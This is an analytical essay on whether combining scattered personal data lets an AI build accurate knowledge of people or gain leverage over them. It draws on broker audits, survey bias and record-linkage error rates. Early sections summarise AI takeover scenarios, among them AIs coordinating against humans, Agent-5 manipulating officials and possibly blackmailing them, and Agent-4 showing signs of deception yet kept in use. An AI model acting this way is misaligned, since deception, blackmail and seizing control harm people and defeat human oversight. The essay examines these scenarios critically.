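# How far access to scattered digital data gives an AI usable knowledge or power

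## The claim that combined data gives power, and the steps it depends on

Data aggregation means combining records held in separate places so that someone can use them together. Credit bureaus, advertisers, police forces and intelligence agencies did this long before modern AI. The newer claim is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can read, write and reason in language. According to this claim, an LLM with access to most networked data could work out almost anything about almost anyone, and that knowledge would amount to power. Versions of the claim appear in warnings about government surveillance and warnings that AI systems could take control from humans altogether.

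Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the strongest recent version of this claim in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of 26 February 2026. He wrote that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can combine these scattered and "individually innocuous data" to give a full account of "any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale.

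Amodei was explaining why Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon (the Department of War of the title) have its models for "any lawful use". The company would not drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, which shuts its products out of defence work. In August, a California judge found the label to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by 2–1 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought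 the full court would probably grant it.

None of that litigation tests the empirical claim that an AI can use combined data to build an accurate picture of any person's life. The Pentagon's chief technology officer did not address that claim either, arguing that the contract needs no further restriction because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2026, Just Security objected in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that this answer works only if buying data from commercial brokers does not count as surveillance. Both arguments concern how surveillance is defined and what is permitted.

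A month before the statement, Amodei had made a larger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, and could then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might generate a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including people who had never said so openly, and it could detect pockets of disloyalty early enough to stamp them out. Amodei hedged much of this, and he was describing future systems. But he moved from getting into computers to understanding people, and then to ruling them, and each step needs its own evidence.

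### What the takeover scenarios assume about data

Accounts of AI takeover rely mostly on factors other than data access, though one might expect them to rely on it even more than accounts of surveillance do.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky summarised these in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, as designing better AI, hacking, manipulating people, generating wealth, planning strategy and developing weapons. The list consists of abilities and does not include a store of personal records, though hacking would give the AI access to many such stores, and the records would presumably help it manipulate people.

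Karnofsky's own argument relies on the number of AIs rather than on superhuman ability. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then supply 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work. That is roughly 300 million years, or enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. The world's working-age population is about 5 billion. The copies could earn money and rent hardware for more copies. Karnofsky argues that if they coordinated against humans, they could win with ordinary human skills. Information about people plays only a minor part in his argument. The AIs might recruit allies through deception or blackmail, threaten political leaders and chief executives, and infiltrate computer systems, chiefly to disable or control equipment.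 He doesn't say where the blackmail material would come from.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives data a larger role. In its scenario, AIs at a fictional company called OpenBrain automate the company's AI research and become expert hackers along the way. Personal data plays little part in this stage of the story, and humans carry out the surveillance that succeeds. The White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy. But in the ending where the race with China continues, a model called Agent-5 uses the company's Slack messages and email to outplay everyone at office politics, and within months it is set to "know everything of consequence" in OpenBrain and the US government.

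In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence by talking with cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders, who use it for hours every day because it is useful to them. Nobody has to piece together scattered records. The scenario mentions blackmail only in a parenthesis, as something Agent-5 might try on an especially stubborn official. A side note adds that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

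The extinction scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book centres on a company named Galvanic and its advanced reasoning model, Sable, according to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* study guide. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling, notes that the book's version includes a large suite of maths problems for Sable to work on, reasoning in raw numerical vectors instead of words, and a pandemic that comes in waves. None of these assumptions about ability and a weapon concerns whose records Sable can read.

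The idea that combined data gives power therefore belongs mainly to the surveillance debate. The takeover scenarios depend mostly on skill, numbers and trust, and data helps only with specific steps, especially persuading or coercing a few named people. Evidence that AI links records badly would greatly weaken Amodei's warning but hardly affect Karnofsky's.

### Access, knowledge and leverage

Both kinds of warning tend to conflate three claims: that someone can access the data, that the data yields true knowledge, and that the knowledge gives leverage. Leverage here means the ability to change what others do, for example by persuasion, payment, threat or control of a system.

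For the US government, access is the easiest of these steps to support. According to press reports collected by Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that adds over 100 billion new records a day. The Supreme Court requires a warrant when the government compels a phone company to hand over location history, but agencies maintain that the requirement does not cover data they buy. A bill to close that gap passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate. None of this access depends on AI. A criminal, a private company or an AI system acting alone would start with far less access, and would have to buy the data, steal it, or win people's trust as Agent-5 does.

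Turning data into knowledge is harder. Older tools joined datasets through shared identifiers such as a name or a telephone number. LLMs are a real advance because they can also read reports, transcripts and posts that nobody has sorted into categories, and researchers have used them to identify the people behind some pseudonymous accounts from the content and style of the writing. But Just Security cites a study in which five LLMs overstated the probability that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. It also cites a 2023 warning from OpenAI that its model could be confidently wrong, though this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The concern about the people reading the output is less dated. Analysts may presume that a machine's answer is correct, and they may reasonably expect more blame for ignoring a flag that turns out to matter than for acting on a false one.

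Accurate knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for leverage. An agency acting on a false conclusion about someone can still deny them an immigration benefit, put them on a watchlist or send an officer to their door, because it already controls those things. *AI 2027* describes the opposite case, in which OpenBrain's researchers have probes that pick up real signs of deception inside a model called Agent-4. But the probes also raise false alarms, the researchers cannot prove which alarms are real, and the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

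AI might also give a government more power even if it found nothing a human reader would have missed. According to Just Security, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War to monitor and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Amodei argues that autocracies have so far needed humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to what people will do. Software that did the reading would remove much of the cost of such a programme and reduce the number of people who could refuse to take part.

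### From record to leverage

Between a stray record and a hold over somebody lie five steps:

1. A correct and current record of the fact exists, somewhere the system can reach.
2. The system ties the record to the right person.
3. The system finds the record among all the others when a question calls for it.
4. The records it has found, taken together, support a true conclusion.
5. Whoever holds the conclusion can use it to change what someone does.

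Access is part of step 1. A conclusion counts as knowledge only if steps 1 to 4 all hold, and step 5 is leverage.

LLMs help with some of these steps more than others. They cannot supply a record that nobody made, but they clearly help with step 3, because they match on meaning where older search tools matched on words. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives an example in which a model asked who is organising a protest can turn up a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", without an analyst typing that person's name. Amodei's essay gives a similar example. He thinks recording every conversation on every street corner would probably be constitutional in the United States. The practical obstacle used to be sorting through the recordings, but AI could transcribe and interpret them all.

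A process with five steps can be much less reliable than any single step. If each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 99% per step, the figure is about 95%, so modest improvements in each step produce a large one overall.

Redundancy, by contrast, can make combined data more reliable. Suppose three independent records each give a person's home address, each is right 90% of the time, and the system accepts any address that at least two of them share. The chance that at least two are right is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%. This is the best argument for expecting aggregation to work even when individual records are poor, but it depends heavily on the records being independent. If three brokers copied the same wrong address from one another, their records amount to only one, and the system will assign the address too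 much confidence.

### Counting the errors

A single figure such as "94% accurate" can leave out most of what a user needs to know. For example, an investigator looking for a woman named Ana Silva might have 100 records that mention the name, 10 about her and 90 about other people who share it. A system that selects 12 records as hers, four of them wrongly, and misses two of hers has still classified 94 of the 100 correctly.

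| | Her records (10) | Other people's records (90) |
|---|---|---|
| System selects | 8 | 4 |
| System leaves out | 2 | 86 |

Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system flags by mistake, here 4 of 90, or about 4%. The task in this example is record linkage, which means deciding which records in different files refer to the same person or thing. In record linkage, a false positive is called a false match, which joins two records that belong to different people. If the investigator's file on Ana Silva starts from one record known to be hers, the system has added four false matches to it. A missed match is a failure to join two records of the same person, and there are two.

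A third of the records in the investigator's file are about somebody else, even though the system classified 94 of 100 records correctly and had a false positive rate of only 4%. A system that selected nothing would have classified 90 correctly, because only 10 of the records were about the right person.

Most such systems give each record a score, and someone chooses the cutoff. With a strict cutoff, the system might select only five records, all of them hers, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. With a loose one, it might select 30, including all ten of hers, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 33%. A blackmailer who needs one true and damaging fact would do better with the strict cutoff. An agency trying not to miss an attacker has reason to choose the loose one, and the people wrongly selected suffer the consequences.

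Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which ten records are really hers. For predictions about people, there may be nobody who knows the correct answer. Just Security points out that if a model flags a man as a threat and he never attacks anyone, analysts cannot tell whether the flag was wrong or something prevented the attack. If he attacks without having been flagged, they cannot tell whether the model failed or nobody could have predicted the attack.

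## Gaps, errors and ageing in the records

Records about people can be faulty before anyone combines them. A fact may be missing, wrong or out of date, and a collection may contain too many people of one kind and too few of another. Measuring these faults requires comparing the records with an outside source of accurate information. Researchers have used voter rolls, survey panels, censuses and the people the records describe.

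### What data brokers hold

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people. Until April 2021, the broker Experian ran a website where marketers could upload names and addresses and buy more information about those people. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) uploaded a list of 35,720 registered voters from North Carolina, divided equally among four racial and ethnic groups. They paid about $500 for the voters' ages, which they already knew because the state publishes them.

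Experian had the right age, to within a year, for 64% of white voters and 51% of Hispanic voters. It had no match for 18% of the white voters and 27% of the Hispanic voters, and the wrong age for the rest. It had the right age for only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26. Everyone in this test was on an official list, so the gaps are probably wider for people who aren't. But Experian sold this file for marketing. The researchers could not access the products it sells for credit, housing and employment decisions, and those products may be better.

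Sapiezynski (2024) reports a similar pattern from five field tests covering 15 brokers. People who have higher incomes or live in affluent areas are more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

Other brokers infer facts about people from the sites their browsers have visited. They attach labels such as "male" or "interested in sports" to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked labels from 19 brokers in late 2016 against a survey panel whose members had reported their own age, sex and interests. Not every broker sold every label. The paper's accuracy figures are what the previous section called precision. For example, of the users that a broker labelled male, an average of 42.3% had reported being men.

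| Label | Labelled users who fit it | Share of the population who fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50% |
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The last column shows roughly the score a broker would get by labelling people at random. The brokers scored lower than that when labelling people by sex, though part of the shortfall may come from the comparison. Neumann and colleagues took the 50% from the general population, so if more women than men joined the panel, chance was below 50% and the brokers did better relative to chance than the table shows. For men aged 25–54, the researchers could usually check only ages 25–44, which may also have lowered the brokers' score. But some of the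 error is real. Precision for "male" was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them, probably because families share devices.

The interest labels look much more accurate, but mostly because so many people like sport and travel. The labels also record only the presence of a trait, so someone without the "interested in sports" label may dislike sport, or the broker may know nothing about them.

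Brokers also build files from offline sources such as vehicle registrations and loyalty cards. Facebook used to let advertisers choose their audience by facts from these files. In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran a separate ad for each fact, so that anyone who saw the ad learned that the fact was in their profile. They then asked 183 US volunteers about 1,432 such facts. The volunteers called about 40% of them "not at all accurate", and the share rose to 56% for facts about investments.

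*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a newer audit, studied companies that offer to find and delete a customer's records at data brokers. When 25 participants reviewed the records these companies had found for them, they judged 41.1% to be correct, 30.7% to be about somebody else and 28.2% unclear. These results look as bad for brokers as the earlier audit's, but much of the problem is a failure of record linkage, since a record about somebody else may be accurate about that person.

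### Credit files and the value of complaints

Credit files are much better. Lenders lose money on wrong ones, and Americans have a legal right to see theirs and dispute the contents. In a 2012 study for Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 people check 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper and dispute whatever looked wrong. One in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got a correction. But the score changed for only slightly more than one in ten, by more than 25 points for about one in 20 and by more than 100 points for one in 250.

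The relevant error rate depends on what the file is used for. The FTC's headline figure was that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for things like car loans. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a handout on the Utah legislature's website, puts the figure at 2.2% when counted per report. It also cites a 2011 study by the Policy & Economic Research Council with a figure below 1%, but that figure includes only corrections that raised a score by 25 points or more. All of these studies miss errors that nobody noticed, and probably most errors in the consumer's favour.

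Most broker files get much less correction than this. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) sent requests to every data broker registered in California, using a state law that gives consumers the right to see or delete their data, and 43% never replied. Stanford University (2026) reported in August that more than 30 brokers have told California they sold data to developers of generative AI. If a developer trains a model on a wrong entry, a later correction at the broker will probably not reach the model.

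### Records that disappear, and records that stay too long

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, checked in October 2023 whether about a million web pages saved by the archive Common Crawl between 2013 and 2023 were still online. A quarter were gone, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. This is a cautious count, because the study classed a page as gone only if there was no valid response or one of nine error codes that clearly mean the page or its server no longer works. A page that still loaded but with completely different text counted as surviving.

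Social media posts disappear faster. Of nearly 5 million tweets that Chapekis and colleagues collected in spring 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June, usually because the whole account was private, suspended or gone. Nearly half of the tweets in Turkish had vanished, so anyone who collects posts a few months late will miss much more from some groups than from others.

Link rot most affects those who haven't already saved copies, such as an AI system that can search only the live web. Every page in the Pew sample still exists in Common Crawl, because that's where the researchers got it. A government or company that has been saving copies for years loses little when the originals disappear.

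Archives keep records after they have stopped being accurate. Kaplan and colleagues cite reporting by The Markup on background checks still listing convictions that should have been expunged or sealed. Government files also become outdated, for instance when a citizenship record predates a person's naturalisation. Outdated entries are worse than gaps in one respect, because a user who finds a blank knows to look elsewhere, while an old address looks exactly like a current one unless the record carries a date.

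### Who gets counted

Location data from phones also has gaps because the set of phones differs from the set of people. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared location data from Facebook and from Veraset, a company that pools data from many apps, with the 2020 census in all 2,478 municipalities of Mexico. The share of the population that Facebook covered hardly varied with the size of the municipality (a correlation of 0.07). Veraset's share was much higher in larger places (0.51), and its coverage was concentrated in wealthier and better connected ones. Veraset also covered only between a tenth and a hundredth as many people as Facebook.

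Phone data can under-represent rich people. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) uses phone records from Santiago, Chile, where the richest of five groups makes up 31.1% of residents but only 14.4% of the phone users in the data. Because people in that group travel over the widest area, a simple average of these records understates how far residents move around.

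Even a very large dataset can cover the population unevenly. *Beyond Distance* (2025) uses data from 25.4 million devices in 11 US metropolitan areas, but the correlation between the number of devices in a neighbourhood and its official population is only 0.64.

### Why two million records can be worth 400

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much damage this kind of imbalance does. Suppose someone wants the average of a quantity over a population of N people but has it for only n of them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the average in the data differs from the true average by

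error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much people differ. If everyone were the same, σ would be zero and a single record would be enough. The middle term depends on how many people are missing for each one present, and it is zero when the data covers everyone. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between the quantity and being in the data (counted as 1 for people who are in it and 0 for people who are not). If a file on incomes includes rich people more often than poor ones, ρ is positive and the average income in the file is too high.

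The formula is an identity, so it holds however the data came about, provided the recorded values are true. Let f = n/N be the share of people in the data. The error equals the covariance between the quantity and being in the data, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f), which equals the expression above.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large academic survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, which means that his supporters were very slightly less likely than other people to report their choice. Now imagine a file with the stated preferences of 1% of the country's roughly 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. For each person in the file, 99 are missing, so the middle term is √99, or about 9.95. In a close race, σ is about 0.5. Ignoring the sign, the error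 is

0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of 0.5/√m, and this equals 0.025 when m is about 400. So the file of 2.3 million is worth a random sample of about 400, which Meng calls its effective sample size. Someone who applied the usual textbook formula to the 2.3 million would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points and be wrong by some 40 times that.

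With ρ = 0.05, which many researchers would regard as a tiny correlation, a far larger file covering half of all eligible voters is also only as informative as a random sample of about 400 people. At 90% coverage, the figure rises to about 3,600. "Access to most networked data" therefore doesn't guarantee a good picture of a population, though the error shrinks towards zero as coverage becomes complete. Nobody can calculate ρ from the file alone, because it has no data on the people it leaves out.

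### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Covid vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to check very large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how many US adults had received a first dose.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
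|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The Ipsos survey was the smallest of the three and by far the most accurate. The CDC figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of its 11 waves. Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post and given tablets and internet access to members who had none, while one of the other surveys reached people through Facebook and the other by text message and email.

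Giving more weight to under-represented groups doesn't always remove a survey's error. Delphi-Facebook's weights left out education, and people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau did adjust Household Pulse for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Presumably the people who answered differed from those who didn't in ways the bureau had no figures for.

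In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accept that it overstated vaccination but say they designed it to detect changes and compare places, and a constant bias does little harm to either. By early May, its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's, where 1 would mean the same order. The ranking had been poor in March, but the states were then so similar that even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. They also point out that Meng's identity applies only to averages and assumes every answer is true.

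Their point about ranking seems right, and Bradley and colleagues also found that the rankings had improved by May. The claim about changes is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that the survey's estimates rose along with the official ones in nearly every state, but this is an easy test because the number of people who have ever had a first dose can only go up. The bias also grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey made vaccination look faster than it was.

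### When one source can correct another

Meng's identity does not apply to individuals. A location dataset that misses most of a poor district can still track one phone there accurately from home to work and back, so the missing neighbours don't matter to an investigator with a named target. In the North Carolina test, Experian had the right age for 79% of the white voters it matched and 69% of the Hispanic ones. That accuracy isn't good, but wrong ages are a different and smaller problem than missing people. A system that must cover everyone, as in Amodei's warning about "any person's life", has both problems.

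Individual errors are also easier to catch if different sources make different mistakes. The FTC's figures imply that about 65 credit reports (2.2% of 2,968) had a serious error, and that these belonged to about 50 people (5% of 1,001). The people affected therefore had a serious error in about 1.3 of their three reports on average. Someone who compared all three would usually have noticed that they disagreed, but might not have known which one was right.

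Gaps in different brokers' files overlap much more than they would by chance. Venkatadri and colleagues found that the four named brokers each had data on 62% to 76% of US Facebook users. If each broker had missed people independently of the others, only about 1% of users would have been missing from all four, but nearly 10% had no broker data at all. Failures to link accounts to files may explain some of the difference, but the result also fits other evidence that brokers tend to miss the same people, especially in poorer areas. Adding another broker of the same type would therefore help less than its size suggests.

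Copying is harder to detect. He and colleagues list other data brokers among the places where brokers get their data, so one firm's mistake can spread to others. Suppose two of the three brokers in the previous section's two-out-of-three vote on an address buy from the same supplier. They always agree, so they always outvote the third. Accuracy drops from about 97% back to 90%, and whenever the supplier is wrong, the system rejects the third broker's address even if it is correct. Nobody seems to have good figures on how common this is. Neumann and colleagues could not even compare different brokers' labels for the same cookie, because they had no way to tell a missing label from a "no".

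Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Reinhart and Tibshirani quote an earlier version of the Bradley paper, which compared how the two big surveys and the CDC ranked the states in March 2021. The surveys' rankings had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.21 and 0.26 with the CDC's. An analyst with only those two surveys might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Adding the third survey, Axios-Ipsos, and weighting all three by size would not have helped, since Axios-Ipsos would have had about 0.3% of the weight. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources much more weight than their size suggests.

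Cross-checking works best when the sources collect their data by different routes and the people supplying data to at least one of them have a strong reason to be accurate. Kaplan and colleagues trusted the voter roll over Experian because people who lie on a voter registration risk prosecution. The two Mexican datasets could help correct each other, because Veraset's gaps depend mostly on wealth and internet access and Facebook's depend more on the age and make-up of the population, but neither includes anyone without a phone.

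LLMs make this sort of comparison much less work, but they still need some sign of where each source got its information. Otherwise they may count copies of one mistake, or of one document somebody planted to mislead, as independent confirmation.

Majority votes also go wrong when facts change. Soon after someone moves house, most records will still give the old address, though all of them may have been independent and correct when made. If only one broker has the new address, the vote will reject it unless the system has the date of each record and gives more weight to the latest.

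## Matching records that belong to the same person

Comparing sources can expose an error only if the records are about the same person. Two files are easy to join when both contain a reliable identifier, such as a Social Security number. Many files have none, so record linkage has to rely on names, birth dates, birthplaces and addresses. Different people can share these details, and clerks sometimes record them incorrectly.

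*Automated Linking of Historical Data* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of an ambiguous match. The 1915 Iowa census lists a Paul Coulter, aged 3 and born in Kansas. The 1940 federal census has two plausible candidates, both born in Kansas: Paul Coater, aged 28, and Paul Courter, aged 29. Coater is the right age, but Courter's surname is closer, and it's possible that neither is the right man.

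### Cleaning and blocking

Linkage programs start by cleaning the records so that trivial differences don't hide a match. They remove punctuation, expand nicknames and often replace each name with a code for its sound. Soundex, a code from the early twentieth century, treats Smith, Smyth and Smythe as one name, but it also treats Meyer and Moore as one name. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) found that using Soundex instead of the original spellings raised the share of false links by an average of 36% and lowered the number of people linked correctly.

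Matching only identical spellings would also miss many people. Enumerators counted St. Louis twice in 1880, and nearly 46% of first names differed between the two counts. When two genealogy companies transcribed the same handwritten 1940 census, they disagreed on a quarter of the surnames.

The next step, blocking, reduces the number of comparisons by comparing only records that share certain details. Comparing every record in one file of 10 million with every record in another of the same size would take 100 trillion comparisons. A program that blocks on sex and state of birth compares a Franklin Jones born in Kentucky only with other men born there. If either record has the wrong state, the program never compares the correct pair. Early historians searched for people within the same county or township, and so missed everyone who had moved away. Most programs now use several blocks, such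 as surname plus first initial and first name plus birth year, so they exclude a true pair only if its two records differ on every block.

### Scoring a pair

For each remaining pair, the program needs to know how strongly the fields point to one person. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, supplied the model that most programs still use. It gives each field two probabilities:

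- m is the probability that the field agrees when the two records are about the same person. Typing errors and changes of name or address keep it below 1.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records are about different people. It is high for common values and low for rare ones.

If a field agrees, the odds that the records match go up by a factor of m/u. If it disagrees, they change by a factor of (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally far below 1.

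Suppose an investigator has one person's record and wants to find that person in a file of 10 million records, which contains exactly one true match.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.008 | 118.75 |
| First name | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Full birth date | 0.95 | 1/29,200 | 27,740 |
| Birth year only | 0.95 | 1/80 | 76 |

The u for a full birth date assumes that birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years of 365 days. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is the right one are about 1 to 10 million. If both names and the full birth date agree, the odds become

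118.75 × 90 × 27,740 / 10,000,000 ≈ 29.6

or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. If the file has only the birth year, they become

118.75 × 90 × 76 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.081

which is a probability of about 8%.

Counting people gives the same result. About 800 others in the file share both names (10 million × 0.008 × 0.01). On average, ten of them also share the birth year, but only 0.03 share the full date. The true record agrees on all three fields about 81% of the time, so an investigator who has only the names and birth year can expect to find about ten wrong records, with an 81% chance of also finding the right one.

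These values of u suit a common name, since about 0.8% of Americans are called Smith. For a surname a hundred times rarer, the birth year alone would be enough for a probability of 89%. But if the person has married and taken a new surname, the factor for the surname drops from 118.75 to about 0.05, and the probability falls from 97% to about 1% even when the full birth date agrees.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the records match. For example, it assumes that two different people who share a surname are no more likely than any other pair to share a first name. This is often false, because people from the same community tend to have both surnames and first names in common. If the first name were five times as common among people with this surname as in the whole file, the 97% would drop to 86%. Twins are harder to tell apart, since they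 share a surname, a birth date and often an address.

Usually nobody knows m and u in advance. Programs estimate them by guessing which pairs match, calculating m and u from that guess, using the results to improve the guess, and repeating until the values barely change.

### Choosing the cutoffs

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. The program links pairs of records that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one. A human checks those in between. Lahiri and Law (2015) explain in *Record Linkage* that this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to human review for any chosen rates of false and missed links.

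A Brazilian study of dengue in pregnancy, *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, used this approach to link stillbirths to dengue notifications. Manually checking the pairs that scored from 16 to 21 added 37 links and raised recall to 83.7%. Of the resulting 168 links, 160 were correct. According to the study, manual checking may be impractical for Brazil's 3 million live births a year.

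When the identifying fields carry little information, no cutoff works well. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, simulated two files of 250 and 300 records with 200 people in common and only four weak identifying fields. Linking every pair that agreed on all four fields found 59% of the true matches, but 41% of the links were false. The most conservative program they tried reduced false links to 8% but found only 17% of the true matches. Their own program found 44% of the true matches, and 57% when it treated one field as something that changes over time, as a postcode does when people move. In both cases, 18% of its links were false.

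### How one false match merges two lives

The last step is to join the linked pairs into profiles. If record A matches B and B matches C, the simplest systems put all three in one profile, even if A and C look nothing alike. One false match can therefore merge two people's profiles. If each person has 20 correctly linked records, the merged profile has 40, and 400 pairs of records (20 × 20) wrongly appear to be about one person.

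Errors also accumulate as profiles grow. If each of 20 links in a profile independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 18%.

Matching programs can easily mistake two people for one. Banks must check their customers against sanctions lists, and the organisation OpenSanctions combines 293 sources of sanctions and related data into one database. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers and different fathers, but OpenSanctions' rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum. If an analyst had accepted the match, the merged profile would have had two addresses and two ID numbers, and later records about either man would have matched it.

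Some merges also trigger others. When OpenSanctions merges two records of a politician, it automatically merges the records that tie them to the same office. Health researchers often keep a permanent map of which records belong together and reuse it for every new project. *Technical challenges of providing record linkage services for research* points out that an operator's mistake in such a system can have very serious consequences.

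### Why two studies disagree about error rates

Economists who trace Americans from one old census to another have tested record linkage more openly than is usual, because the names are public. But they usually have only a name, an age and a birthplace to match on, so their task is closer to the 8% case above than to the 97% case.

Bailey and colleagues ran several published algorithms to match the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina to the 1940 census. When an algorithm disagreed with people trained to match records, two reviewers judged its choice alongside the people's choice and other close candidates.

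| Method | Boys linked | Links that reviewers rejected | Boys linked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human linkers | 45% | 4% | 43% |
| Statistical model, strict cutoff | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| Uncommon names only | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Model trained on human decisions | 52% | 29% | 37% |
| Unique combinations of name and age | about 40% | 32% | about 28% |
| Statistical model, loose cutoff | 46% | 37% | 29% |

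The algorithms therefore failed to link 63% to 79% of the boys correctly. About 15% were probably impossible to find, because they had died or emigrated or the census had missed them.

Abramitzky and colleagues, who developed most of these algorithms, report much lower error rates. At their request, a laboratory at Brigham Young University linked the 1910 and 1920 censuses and compared the results with family trees that users of the website FamilySearch had built. The standard version of the name-and-age method disagreed with the trees on 4.8% of links, a stricter version on 2.9%, and the statistical model on 2.4%. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, which here means the share of links that are false, or one minus precision.

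Much of the gap comes from which people each study counted. The standard method made about 11 million links, but the family trees also had a link for only 3.4 million of those people. These people were certainly in both censuses, because relatives had traced them there. Bailey and colleagues also counted boys who were dead or abroad by 1940, for whom any link is false. Abramitzky and colleagues got similar figures when they counted people this way. When they included men in their Iowa data whom human linkers had failed to find, an average of 15% of links were wrong, rising to 30% for the worst method.

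An algorithm's link may be right even if human linkers found no match. Bailey's team told its linkers to reject any link they weren't completely certain about, so they probably rejected some correct ones. But the team also built an artificial file in which it knew every correct match, by adding realistic errors to the birth certificates and mixing in boys from neighbouring states. The algorithms' error rates on this file were mostly only slightly lower than those based on the human linkers' decisions, so most of the rejected links were probably false.

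Bailey's team also linked a sample of the birth certificates, in which a name can be unique even if it is common in the population. When the researchers linked all the certificates instead, false links from one version of the name-and-age method fell from 25% to 20%, but no method got below 15%.

Both teams also tested the algorithms on a set of Union Army veterans whom genealogists had traced using pension files and other sources. Bailey's team found that 10% to 24% of these links were false. Abramitzky's team found that 5% to 10% were false for the most cautious methods and around 30% for the least cautious. So the teams disagree less about the algorithms than their headline figures suggest. For an investigator who doesn't know whether the target is in the file, Bailey's figures are the better guide.

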